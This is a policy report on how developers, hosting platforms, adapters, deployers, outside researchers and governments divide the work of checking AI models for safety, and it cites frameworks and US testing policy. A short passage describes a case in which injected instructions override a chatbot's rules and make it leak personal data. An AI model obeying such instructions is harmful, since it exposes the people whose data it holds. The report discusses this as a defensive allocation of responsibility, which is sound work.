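# Dividing the Work of Checking AI Models for Safety Among Developers, Hosting Platforms, Deployers, Researchers and Regulators

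## The AI model supply chain and why no single party can check every model

An AI model is a set of numerical parameters, stored in files, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a written request into an output such as a paragraph or a picture. Training a leading model takes scarce expertise and a great deal of data and computing power, so most organisations that use AI models build on one that someone else trained, and often on a copy that another party has since altered. Researchers call this arrangement the AI supply chain, or value chain.

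Any party in the chain could check a model for safety, for example by testing whether it produces illegal images or leaks personal data, but none can check everything. A developer cannot foresee every later use, and a website that distributes millions of models cannot examine each one. The parties therefore need a way to divide the work, including both the checks made before anything has gone wrong and those made after someone complains.

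### From training to app

The chain is easiest to follow with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For example, the company Stability AI is the initial developer of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. It trained the model and released the parameters under a licence that forbids certain uses.

The next party in the chain is the adapter, anyone who changes an existing model. A hobbyist might fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL, which means continuing its training on a small set of new images until it reliably reproduces a drawing style, a cartoon character or a particular face. Other adapters merge two models, or compress one so that it runs on a cheaper machine. A model changed in any of these ways is called a derivative. The hobbyist uploads the derivative to a hosting platform, a service where third parties post models for others to find, download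 or run, ideally with a model card, which describes the model's training, uses, limits and test results. For image models the platform might be Civitai, which held tens of thousands of tuned models in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of how such platforms govern what they host.

A small software firm then downloads the derivative and builds it into a photo-editing app. That firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use in a product, service or workplace. Its customers type requests and get pictures. Some of the pictures may show people who have never heard of the app. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call people in this position recipients: they experience the AI's action without having had any part in producing it. (Terms differ between authors. Reed and colleagues use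 "deployer" for the party that adapts a model, while the EU's AI Act uses it for the party they call the user.)

Each party in the supply chain can help stop people from using an AI model to make sexual images of a real person without consent. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024, lists measures for each. The initial developer can screen the training data, and both the developer and the adapter can add content filters. The hosting platform can enforce a rule against models tailored to this purpose, and the app maker can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse. Each measure has gaps. Anyone who runs the adapted model on a home computer bypasses the app, and filters in separate code around the model are easy to remove. Researchers, journalists and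 regulators can investigate from outside the chain, but they depend on the access that the parties inside it allow.

Real chains are more complicated than this one. Fine-tuning may happen several times or not at all, and Partnership on AI notes that many firms work at more than one stage. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the whole chain. They started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the business relationships described there. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations. They call one organisation upstream of another, and the second downstream, if the first supplies something that materially enables the second's AI work. The map is densest around the big providers and includes only organisations, so adapters made by hobbyists barely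 appear in it.

### What hosting platforms offer, and how large they have become

Hosting platforms differ from other AI services because they let third parties upload models. Gorwa and Veale include Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose platform, along with specialised sites such as Civitai and ordinary software repositories such as GitHub, where people also post models. They exclude Midjourney, a popular image generator, because people can query its models but not post their own.

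Hugging Face's hosting business began as a single place to find models and download them in a usable format. It then added ways to use models without downloading them. A widget on a model's page lets a visitor try it in the browser. "Spaces" are small web applications that users build around a model and share. One-click deployment sends a model to a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, and a paid product called Inference Endpoints runs it on infrastructure that Hugging Face manages. Another paid product, AutoTrain, lets customers train a model on a dataset they upload, without writing code.

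A platform that only stores files learns little about what happens to them after download, but one that runs the model itself can monitor usage much as an app maker can, a similarity Partnership on AI also notes. It can also switch off these extra features while leaving the files in place.

Hugging Face hosted a little over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. Three years later it had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, with over 18 million users and 200,000 companies, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, gave these figures when Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy the platform for $12.93 billion.

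As of 4 December 2026, Nvidia still aimed to close its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory clearance, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

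Competition officials care about chips and market power, but the deal also matters for who checks models. Huang says Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. He promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and says Nvidia can help improve its safety and model evaluation. That may well happen, but a company that develops models would still be in charge of the platform that handles complaints about them.

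### Why a model is harder to judge than a post or a video

Two methods of checking videos do not work well for models. A moderator can watch a video to find out what is in it, and software can recognise a copy of a known illegal file by its digital fingerprint. Gorwa and Veale attribute the difficulty with models to two properties.

Generative models memorise parts of their training data, but nobody can find this content by reading the model file. To test a language model for memorisation, a researcher enters a phrase from the training data and checks whether the model continues with the words that followed it there. GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, memorised at least 1% of its training data. That figure is old and concerns one text model, so it isn't a rate for models in general. The test also requires some of the training data, which the hosting platform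 often doesn't have.

Models can also rebuild information that no single training item contained, which Gorwa and Veale call semantic reconstruction. An audio model may reproduce a person's voice saying words the person never said. A text model may assemble a biography from facts scattered over many web pages, some of which the subject had deliberately kept apart. Even full access to the training data might not reveal the problem, because the harm lies in the combination. It is also unclear whether a model should count as equivalent to an illegal image simply because it could produce one, or only once somebody publishes the prompt that triggers it.

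Models are also tools, and most of the harm a tool does depends on who picks it up. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things that a platform might judge:

- the intended use, which the platform can read from the model card or infer from the title;
- realised misuse, which it has to learn about from events in the world;
- potential use, which it has to estimate from the model's capabilities.

They liken these to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability (responsibility regardless of intent or knowledge). Intended use is by far the easiest to assess, but it can be very misleading. The face-swapping program *deepfakes_faceswap* was hosted on GitHub with a notice that it was not for "inappropriate content". Yet some contributors opened anonymous accounts to work on it, which is unusual on a site where programmers build reputations and suggests that they knew how others would use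 it.

A model can do more harm than a single abusive image because, when connected to an automated account, it can produce new ones indefinitely. Each image harms the person in it and those who see it. Fingerprint matching is of little help against new images because it only recognizes copies of known ones.

### Looking for harmful models, and waiting for complaints

Proactive moderation means looking for harmful models before anyone has complained about them. Gorwa and Veale recommend a relatively simple version: scanning model cards and descriptions for keywords and flagging suspicious entries for review. This will catch careless uploaders, but determined ones can lie or say nothing. In 2023, Civitai's rules provided for human review of new images from models of real people, but apparently only if the uploader had labelled the model as such. The news site 404 Media found users hiding their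 purpose with coded training terms.

Reactive moderation means examining and acting on a model after a report, an incident or a legal notice. GPT-4chan is the best-known early case. In 2022 the YouTuber and machine learning researcher Yannic Kilcher tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He ran the chatbot on the same board, where it posted over 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Other researchers objected. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, indicated that the model could stay if Kilcher added clearer warnings and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. The staff later decided to block access completely because they could not find a form of gating (making users register, identify themselves or accept terms before a download) that would confine the model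 to research. The company had no content policy that covered the case, so it worked out its position publicly on the model's discussion page.

By the time a platform reacts to a harmful model, users may already have copies that the platform cannot remove. When Civitai tightened its rules on depictions of real people, one user reported spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. Checking models proactively could in principle stop a harmful one before it spreads, but someone would have to judge harm that has not happened yet, across a catalogue in which most models are probably harmless.

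### The case for moving part of the analysis outside the platform

Gorwa and Veale use these difficulties to build an argument about analytic capacity, meaning the staff, skill, tools, computing power and access needed to judge what a model can do. They start with the size of the platforms. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, and even Hugging Face was small compared with the social networks that courts and regulators have in mind, which have moderation departments.

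The analysis is expensive. GitHub's experience with *youtube-dl*, a program for downloading online videos, shows how costly one contested case can be. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded the program's removal, claiming that it circumvented copy protection. GitHub complied, then restored the program after public protest and, apparently, legal advice on whether the technology it bypassed counted as protection at all. GitHub then set up a $1 million defence fund for developers facing similar demands. It had a wealthy owner in Microsoft, and an engineer could read the program's code line by line, which isn't possible with a model's parameters.

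Gorwa and Veale found little evidence that serious, holistic analysis of models can easily be automated, so small staffs and high costs remain a problem. Civitai ran uploaded images through Amazon's Rekognition image classifier, and its users complained that automated filtering removed legitimate material while seriously problematic models stayed up.

Gorwa and Veale conclude that platforms need far more analytic capacity than they have, and that realistically some of it will have to come from outside. Social media offers precedents, including independent fact-checkers and trusted flaggers, which are outside bodies whose reports a platform handles with priority. Gorwa and Veale say explicitly that outside help does not release platforms from their responsibilities. A platform still has to decide what to do with an outsider's claim, which may be mistaken or malicious, so they also propose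 evidence packs, which are standard templates for what a complaint about a model should contain.

The argument's premise about size now needs qualifying. Nvidia's price for Hugging Face is nearly three times the platform's 2023 valuation of about $4.5 billion, and a subsidiary of Nvidia could hardly claim that it lacked the money. But Hugging Face's catalogue has grown about tenfold since 2023, and the sale does not help platforms the size of Civitai. The premise about automation rests on the tools of 2023 and looks the most likely to become outdated. Language models can now read documents in bulk, as they did with over 13,000 in the mapping project by Cen and colleagues, and reading model cards is a similar job. Finding out what a model can do when its card omits this or misstates it is a different job. The argument gives good reason to think that platforms cannot do the work alone, but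 it does not settle which outsiders should do which part, or who should pay them.

### The accountability horizon

More money would let a platform hire more testers, but it would do much less to extend what the platform can see. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit beyond which a party cannot see up or down its own chain. A party may have little understanding of others even one or two steps away. For the image model in the example above, each party can see roughly the following.

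| Party | What it can usually see | What usually lies beyond its horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Initial developer | Its training data and its own test results | Most derivatives, and uses after download |
| Adapter | The new training images and the changes they were meant to produce | The original training data, and who uses the derivative |
| Hosting platform | The files, the model card, user comments, and any use on its own servers | Both sets of training data, and use elsewhere |
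| Deployer | Its own app, its customers' requests and their complaints | How others trained the model, and faults they found but did not publish |

Requiring everyone to disclose more would address only one of the three reasons Reed and colleagues give for why knowledge of a risk does not get passed down the chain. A party may know of a risk and keep it confidential for commercial reasons, and a duty to share would help there. A party may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of components that different parties built, and not appear until someone uses the finished system.

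System prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a language model out of users' sight, can interact in ways that no single company sees. Several companies in one chain may each add a prompt, and each sees only its own. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that if the product then treats some demographic group worse than others, no company can tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination. The paper treats this as a case of the accountability horizon. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a related problem with explanations. A downstream developer who must explain a prediction but cannot probe the upstream models directly has to rely on explanations from other providers, which can make the final explanation less reliable.

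Components that each test well may still be unsafe in combination. Cobbe and colleagues observe that statistical guarantees may fail once someone combines the components, and that different parties may have tested their parts against different threats. When a fault passes down the chain, the firm at the end may not notice it until the system behaves oddly, and may then struggle to find where it began.

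Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about AI that companies rent out over the internet, where the provider keeps the model on its own servers. Open weights change what each party can see. People who adapt the model and outside researchers can run any test on the model itself without asking permission, which customers of a rented service cannot do. But the initial developer loses the record of requests that a rented service would have given it. So the people best able to examine an open-weight model may not know how it is being used, and the deployer who does know may lack the skill to examine it.

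## How to decide which party should do which analysis

The obvious rule is to give each analysis to the party best placed to do it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) takes this approach. It gives AI developers the main responsibility for evaluating what they build, because they know and control it. Companies that run applications are well placed to study wider social effects, because they may have data on how people use their products.

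But "best placed" can mean several things, and the party that is best placed in one sense often isn't in another. The developer knows its model best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. A researcher with no stake in the result may be unable to act on it.

### Six criteria for assigning a task

Which party should do an analysis depends mainly on six criteria: knowledge of the model, access to its weights (the trained parameters) and usage data, specialist skill, independence from the party being examined, ability to act on the result, and cost.

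*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a model's initial developers have the most insight into its design, development and baseline capabilities. They know much less about how it is used. According to Reed and colleagues, users understand best how they will use a model, and so what is at risk if it fails.

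With open-weight models, a party can have the weights without knowing how others use them. Access to weights matters because a tester needs to be able to do at least what an abuser could. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that if users can fine-tune a model for a harmful purpose, the people who write the tests must be able to fine-tune it too.

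An analysis may require expertise that has little to do with AI. Judging whether a model would help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist, and NIST warns that developers may have neither that expertise nor access to it.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays for its work. A company that tests its own product has an obvious conflict of interest, and so does an outside evaluator that relies on repeat business from AI companies.

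People drawing up a list of duties can easily forget to consider whether each party is able to act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, which can undermine risk management when those users lack practical control.

Cost here means what a particular party would need to spend to do the task, given the staff and tools it already has, regardless of who should pay for it.

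For an open-weight model, the parties tend to compare roughly as follows, though a large adapter may do better than a small developer on several criteria.

| Party | Knowledge of the model | Access | Specialist skill | Independence | Ability to act | Cost to this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial developer | Best for the base model, poor for derivatives | Weights; usage only on its own services | High in AI, patchy in other fields | Low | Can delay or change a release but not recall it | Fairly low per test |
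| Adapter | Knows its own changes | Weights; rarely usage | From hobbyist to expert | Low | Can fix or withdraw the derivative | Often more than it can afford |
| Hosting platform | Files and model card | Weights of all it hosts; usage only on its own servers | Thin for the size of the catalogue | Middling | Can remove or restrict a model for all its users | Small per model, huge in total |
| Deployer | Mostly what others document | Weights if it runs the model; the best usage data | Knows its own sector | Low about its product, higher about the model | Can change or stop its own product | Moderate, since it tests one use |
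| Outside researcher | What others publish and tests reveal | Weights; little usage data | High within a speciality | High if the money comes from elsewhere | Can publish and report | High without a grant or fee |
| Government | What it can demand | Weights; records where the law allows | High in classified fields, uneven elsewhere | High towards companies | Can order, fine and prosecute | High, and taxpayers usually pay |

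No party does well on everything. Parties with more knowledge are almost always less independent, so assigning a task to one party means accepting a known weakness or having another party make up for it.

### Who is capable, and who is suitable

Thurnherr and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding who should develop an evaluation, meaning who should design the test. They treat running the test and interpreting the results as separate jobs, although they concede that the boundaries blur.

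The first step in assigning an analysis is to rule out parties that lack the skill, security clearance, model access or money to do it. The choice among the rest depends on who would produce an effective test fastest and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a capable party's interests conflict with the public's, the choice also depends on whether a public body could tell that the test didn't work, and how long that would take.

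The easier it is for others to verify a test, the less independent its author needs to be. A company's own test is more acceptable if an outsider can rerun it and check whether it detects what it is meant to detect. A test that nobody else can inspect should come from someone with no stake in the result.

They work through three examples. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may draw on classified information and needs deep access to the model, so they assign it to government AI safety institutes. They suggest that public bodies fund several outside groups to test whether a model helps people with unclassified biological information, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for a test of cyber misuse that only involves sending requests to the model, because there is plenty of expertise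 outside government.

Other industries follow a similar pattern. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) drew on nine evaluation regimes. According to Thurnherr and colleagues' summary of the findings, public bodies, or private evaluators they appoint, take a larger part where risks are high and information is sensitive, but too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient.

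The procedure has an important gap for open-weight models. It covers only governments, AI companies and independent evaluators, so it offers little guidance on a hobbyist's derivative model or the platform that hosts it. It also doesn't set how much each criterion counts, so two sensible people could apply it to the same test and disagree.

### The Partnership on AI matrix

The matrix that Partnership on AI published in July 2024 after its workshop with GitHub does include adapters and hosting platforms. For each of 15 measures, it marks each of four parties as a primary actor, marks it as having a role that "merits exploration", or leaves it unmarked. The version below uses "deployer" for what Partnership on AI calls an app developer.

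| Stage | Measure | Primary actor | Merits exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Developer | Adapter |
| Prevent | Run internal and external safety evaluations | Developer | Adapter, deployer |
| Prevent | Disclose that content is AI-generated | Developer, deployer | |
| Prevent | Provide guidance and tools for downstream use | Developer | Adapter, hosting platform |
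| Prevent | Publish a responsible AI licence | Developer | |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosting platform | |
| Prevent | Add safety measures for specific uses | Adapter, deployer | |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Developer | |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Developer | Adapter |
| Prevent | Sign or fingerprint the model | Developer | |
| Detect | Monitor misuse and user feedback | Developer, deployer | Adapter, hosting platform |
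| Detect | Set up incident reporting channels | Developer, hosting platform, deployer | Adapter |
| Respond | Enforce consequences for policy violations | Hosting platform, deployer | |
| Respond | Plan for incidents and for withdrawing models | Developer, hosting platform | Adapter |
| Respond | Develop and follow transparency reporting standards | Developer, hosting platform, deployer | |

Developers have a primary role in 12 of the 15 measures, deployers in six, hosting platforms in five and adapters in only one. Adapters also have seven of the ten marks for further exploration, so the workshop participants evidently thought that adapters should do something but had not settled what. This is a serious omission because fine-tuning is one of the main ways a model loses its safeguards. Partnership on AI says that adapters may deserve closer policy attention as that part of the industry matures.

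Hosting platforms have no role in safety evaluations, not even one to explore. They are tasked with moderating models, which can include judging whether a model has undergone appropriate testing "as evidenced by the documentation". To do this, the platform reads what the uploader wrote about the tests. This takes little enough effort to do often, but it provides no new evidence about the model.

Eight measures have a single primary actor, and all eight concern prevention. The five measures for detecting and responding to harm each have two or three primary actors. Some of that overlap makes sense, since every company needs its own channel for complaints. But the matrix doesn't specify who should investigate a complaint about a model that several parties have handled.

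The matrix also has no column for outsiders, although one of its measures calls for external evaluations. Partnership on AI presents the matrix as an initial consensus and still lists which actors best suit which measures as an open question.

### NIST's list of roles

The NIST draft covers more parties but a narrower set of harms. It deals with deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, from weapons development to sexual images made without consent, and leaves out accidents. Most of it addresses initial developers. A shorter part suggests roles for eight other groups:

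- compute providers, such as cloud companies, can protect model weights from theft;
- hosting platforms can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and monitor and report evidence of it;
- adapters, application developers and deployers can manage the risks of their own changes and settings, starting from what the initial developer tells them;
- distribution platforms, such as app stores, can set terms, monitor misuse and add safeguards to models that people use directly through them;
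- third-party evaluators and auditors can complement developers' tests and help define standards;
- academics and other external researchers can invent better safeguards and measurements;
- government agencies can study sensitive risks in classified settings and enforce the law;
- users and the public can report misuse and flaws.

This adds the outsiders missing from the Partnership on AI matrix. The two documents largely agree on hosting platforms, since NIST also assigns them rules and monitoring but no testing. Grouping adapters with deployers is less helpful, because a hobbyist who publishes a derivative model and a bank that runs a chatbot can see and stop different things.

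The guideline is voluntary, and NIST does not seem to have finalised it. NIST's publications list, updated on 2 March 2026, still had the second draft under "current drafts". This is weak evidence on its own, because the list also included the first draft, which the second had replaced, but there is no sign of a final version since.

### Splitting up a single evaluation

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) proposes another way to divide the work. It starts with licensed outside organisations that check whether an AI system meets set criteria, a kind of body that several US states have begun to write into law. It then separates the jobs surrounding each check.

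Legislators decide which uses need a check, and standards bodies decide what to measure. The verification organisation tests the system, reports what it finds, and leaves regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what should happen next. A separate body licenses the verifiers and reviews their work. Companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator chooses the verifier so that no company picks its own.

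This can provide independence without giving up the other criteria. A verifier can use a company's information and money even though someone else appoints it. Kalkar and colleagues also tie each finding to a particular version, setting and use. The same model may help screen job applicants and draft emails, and only the screening may need an outside check. If someone changes the model, the verifier has to review the finding again.

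Many of the bodies in this scheme do not exist yet, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have some stake in the growth of outside evaluation. The scheme would also require far too much work for most models on a hosting platform. It suits a product that affects many people's jobs or schooling much better than one of several thousand tuned image models.

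### When to do the same check twice

Sometimes it is worth having two parties check the same thing, but how much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose that a platform hosts 1,000 harmful models and that one check misses 20% of them, or 200. If a second check also misses 20%, for unrelated reasons, it misses 40 of those 200, so the two checks together miss 4%. If the second checker instead only reads the first one's report and accepts it, all 200 models still get through, and the two checks together miss 20%.

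Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. The chance that both miss a harmful model is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it when the first already has. If both testers use the same public test prompts, that second chance might be 60% instead of 20%, and together they would miss 12% of harmful models.

Financial independence does not guarantee statistical independence. A university lab with no ties to a developer will miss the same problems as the developer if it uses the developer's test. Two teams at one company could make quite different mistakes, but their employer would still want favorable results. A useful second check needs different methods or data, and for a contentious result, the people doing it also need different interests.

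Checks on a model alone, however many, will not catch a fault that comes from combining it with other components. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) identifies this gap in current evaluations. Money for repeated checks on the model would be better spent testing the combination once.

Duplicating checks also increases false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 harmful models are among 99,000 harmless ones, each check wrongly flags 5% of the harmless models, and the checks' errors are independent.

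| Rule | Harmful models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 800 | 4,950 |
| Two checks, a flag from either counts | 960 | About 9,650 |
| Two checks, both must flag | 640 | About 250 |

Counting a flag from either check catches 160 more harmful models than using one check alone, but it also raises about 4,700 more false alarms, or about 29 for each extra harmful model caught. That could be reasonable if a flag only leads to a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for deleting models automatically. Requiring both checks to agree before deletion is safer for uploaders, though it misses more harmful models.

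A second check is most justified when a mistake would be severe and hard to undo. Releasing a model's weights is one example, because the developer cannot afterwards shut down the systems that others build with them, as Partnership on AI notes. A second check is also more justified when the first party has a conflict of interest or the method is untried. When a mistake is easy to correct, rerunning a sample of the first party's tests usually makes more sense. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their proposed common fund for replication and retesting, and neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto this work.

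### One model, followed through every party

Suppose a man fine-tunes an open-weight image generator on photographs of a woman he knows so that it makes sexual pictures of her. He uploads the tuned model to a hosting platform under a vague title, and an app maker later adds it to a menu of styles.

Before any of this, the initial developer could have tested whether the base model makes sexual images and recognisable people, and whether a little fine-tuning restores abilities that the developer tried to remove. Partnership on AI suggests this sort of test, in which the developer deliberately tunes the model to behave as badly as possible. But the developer cannot test a derivative that does not exist yet, and it may never hear of this one.

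The adapter knows exactly what the derivative does and could check it with very little effort, but he is also the wrongdoer, so his model card is very weak evidence. An honest adapter, such as someone who tunes the same generator to imitate watercolours, can check whether the tuning has accidentally weakened its safeguards, and nobody else is better placed to do so.

The hosting platform is the first party after the adapter that can examine the finished derivative, and it can stop further downloads. It can easily read the title, model card, sample pictures and comments, which may show that the model depicts a real person but won't show whether that person agreed.

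The woman knows she did not agree, but no test of the model can establish that, so any division of the work has to give her a way to report it. NIST's list includes the public for this purpose, while the Partnership on AI matrix covers the public only through reporting channels that companies set up.

An outside researcher can help if the platform lacks the skill to run the model. But testing the model directly would create another abusive picture of her, and NIST lists generating such images among the simulations that may be too dangerous or unethical to carry out. A careful tester might instead check separately whether the model reproduces her face in an ordinary portrait and whether it makes sexual images of invented adults. If it does both, that would be strong evidence that it can make sexual images of her, though not the proof that a direct test would give.

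The app maker can see whether customers ask for her by name, block those requests and stop offering the model, but this protects her only within the app. Police and regulators can take action against the man, and perhaps compel the platform to identify him, but usually not in time to stop the first copies.

Under the six criteria, the developer should be responsible for testing the base model, and the platform for examining the derivative and deciding what to do about its listing. The app maker should be responsible for monitoring its app, and the authorities for investigating the uploader. The researcher gives the platform evidence but does not make the decision.

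### The objection that shared responsibility becomes nobody's

When many parties are involved, each can blame another. The platform can blame the uploader, the app maker can blame the platform, and the developer can point to a licence that forbade the use. Partnership on AI warns of responsibility "falling through the cracks", and its own matrix can be criticized for the same problem wherever it names several primary actors.

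The usual reply is that the parties can share the overall work as long as each task has one named owner. This is the central principle of the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. The framework calls for "exactly one accountable party per activity". Others may do some of the work, but the accountable party has to answer for it.

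CoSAI illustrates the principle with a customer service chatbot. An attacker slips it instructions that override its rules, and it reveals personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping one customer's systems apart from another's. The application developer is responsible for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could reach and for responding to the incident. Investigators can then ask which controls failed and who must repair each one.

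Reed and colleagues argue against putting the whole regulatory burden on any one party because that would make it liable for things it neither knows nor controls. Giving each task a single owner is compatible with their view, since different parties can own different tasks.

This principle is hard to keep, and CoSAI itself departs from it for the most autonomous AI agents, where the provider of the agent platform and the application developer share accountability for what the agent does. Those may be the cases in which it is hardest to work out who was at fault. In May 2026, a NIST workshop drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. They stressed that the people who respond to AI incidents need clear responsibilities across vendors, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The workshop also identified a need for stronger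 contract terms on vendors' duties and on notifying others of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Contracts can settle who is responsible for each check when companies buy from one another. They help less with open-weight models, where the developer's only link to someone who adapts the model may be a licence that nobody enforces. Under CoSAI's definitions, anyone who significantly modifies a model for distribution counts as a model provider and must validate its safety. In the example above, the man who tuned the model would therefore be responsible for its safety test. CoSAI's nearest equivalent to a hosting platform is the "AI platform provider", whose listed duties include providing secure infrastructure and reliable service but not assessing what uploaded models can do.

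The owner of a task also has to be identifiable, willing and able to do it. Where that is doubtful, the scheme should name a substitute in advance. For public derivatives, the natural substitute is the hosting platform, since it has the files and can act on the result. That would close the gap left by anonymous adapters, but it would also give the hardest cases to the party with the most models to check.

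## Testing by developers, governments, adapters and deployers

A model's developers can test it before anyone else has a copy. Capability tests measure what the model could do to help someone cause harm, for example by having it try to break into a simulated computer network. Safeguard tests measure how often it refuses to help. Anyone who copies the model's weights also gets the safeguards that come from its training, but not any separate filters.

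### What developers test, and what they publish

The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released the open-weight language model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company published coding results, but none on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to attackers who try to take over the model while it works as an agent, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates AI models for NIST. Anyone who wanted to know about those risks had to test the model themselves or wait for someone else to do it.

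Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained in controlled environments to find security flaws. On 14 August, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at this that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Only selected security partners could use the model during that time.

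Anthropic had done something similar in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A developer can widen access to a closed model in steps and stop if something goes wrong. For Z.ai, the two weeks were the last chance to change its model before losing control of the copies.

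Results that developers publish about their own models deserve some caution, even when they are honest. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no developer could train on the answers. EU law requires some developers to give information to the firms that build on their models, but a firm that receives only results from the developer's preferred benchmarks may still get the wrong impression.

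Several large US companies have promised to let outsiders check their safety controls under the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary. Each signer agrees to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord sets no common test method and creates no government-appointed auditor, so presumably each company will choose and pay its own, which is the arrangement Kalkar and colleagues designed their common fund to avoid.

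### Executive Order 14409

The US government was already testing some models before the order. CAISI had voluntary agreements with major developers to look for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Decoder reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed such agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for any public account of the tests.

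President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process, which a legal summary on Mondaq describes roughly as follows:

1. A developer submits a model to the government for evaluation.
2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model passes the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
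4. If it does, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners.

The developer and the government may choose those partners together, but the order contains no criteria for the choice. (Another part of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.)

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House abandoned plans to sign the order in May because of concerns about slowing American innovation. The final text also states that its section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

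Assigning the classified test to government fits the procedure Thurnherr and colleagues propose, since few others could lawfully see the material. But outsiders cannot check a secret threshold. The benchmark also covers only cyber capability, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days also depend on developers volunteering. A Chinese company has little reason to offer its next model to the NSA, so the US government is left to test models like GLM-5.3 after their release.

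### The framework since August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The large AI companies had seen the rules by September, but open-source developers had largely missed the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

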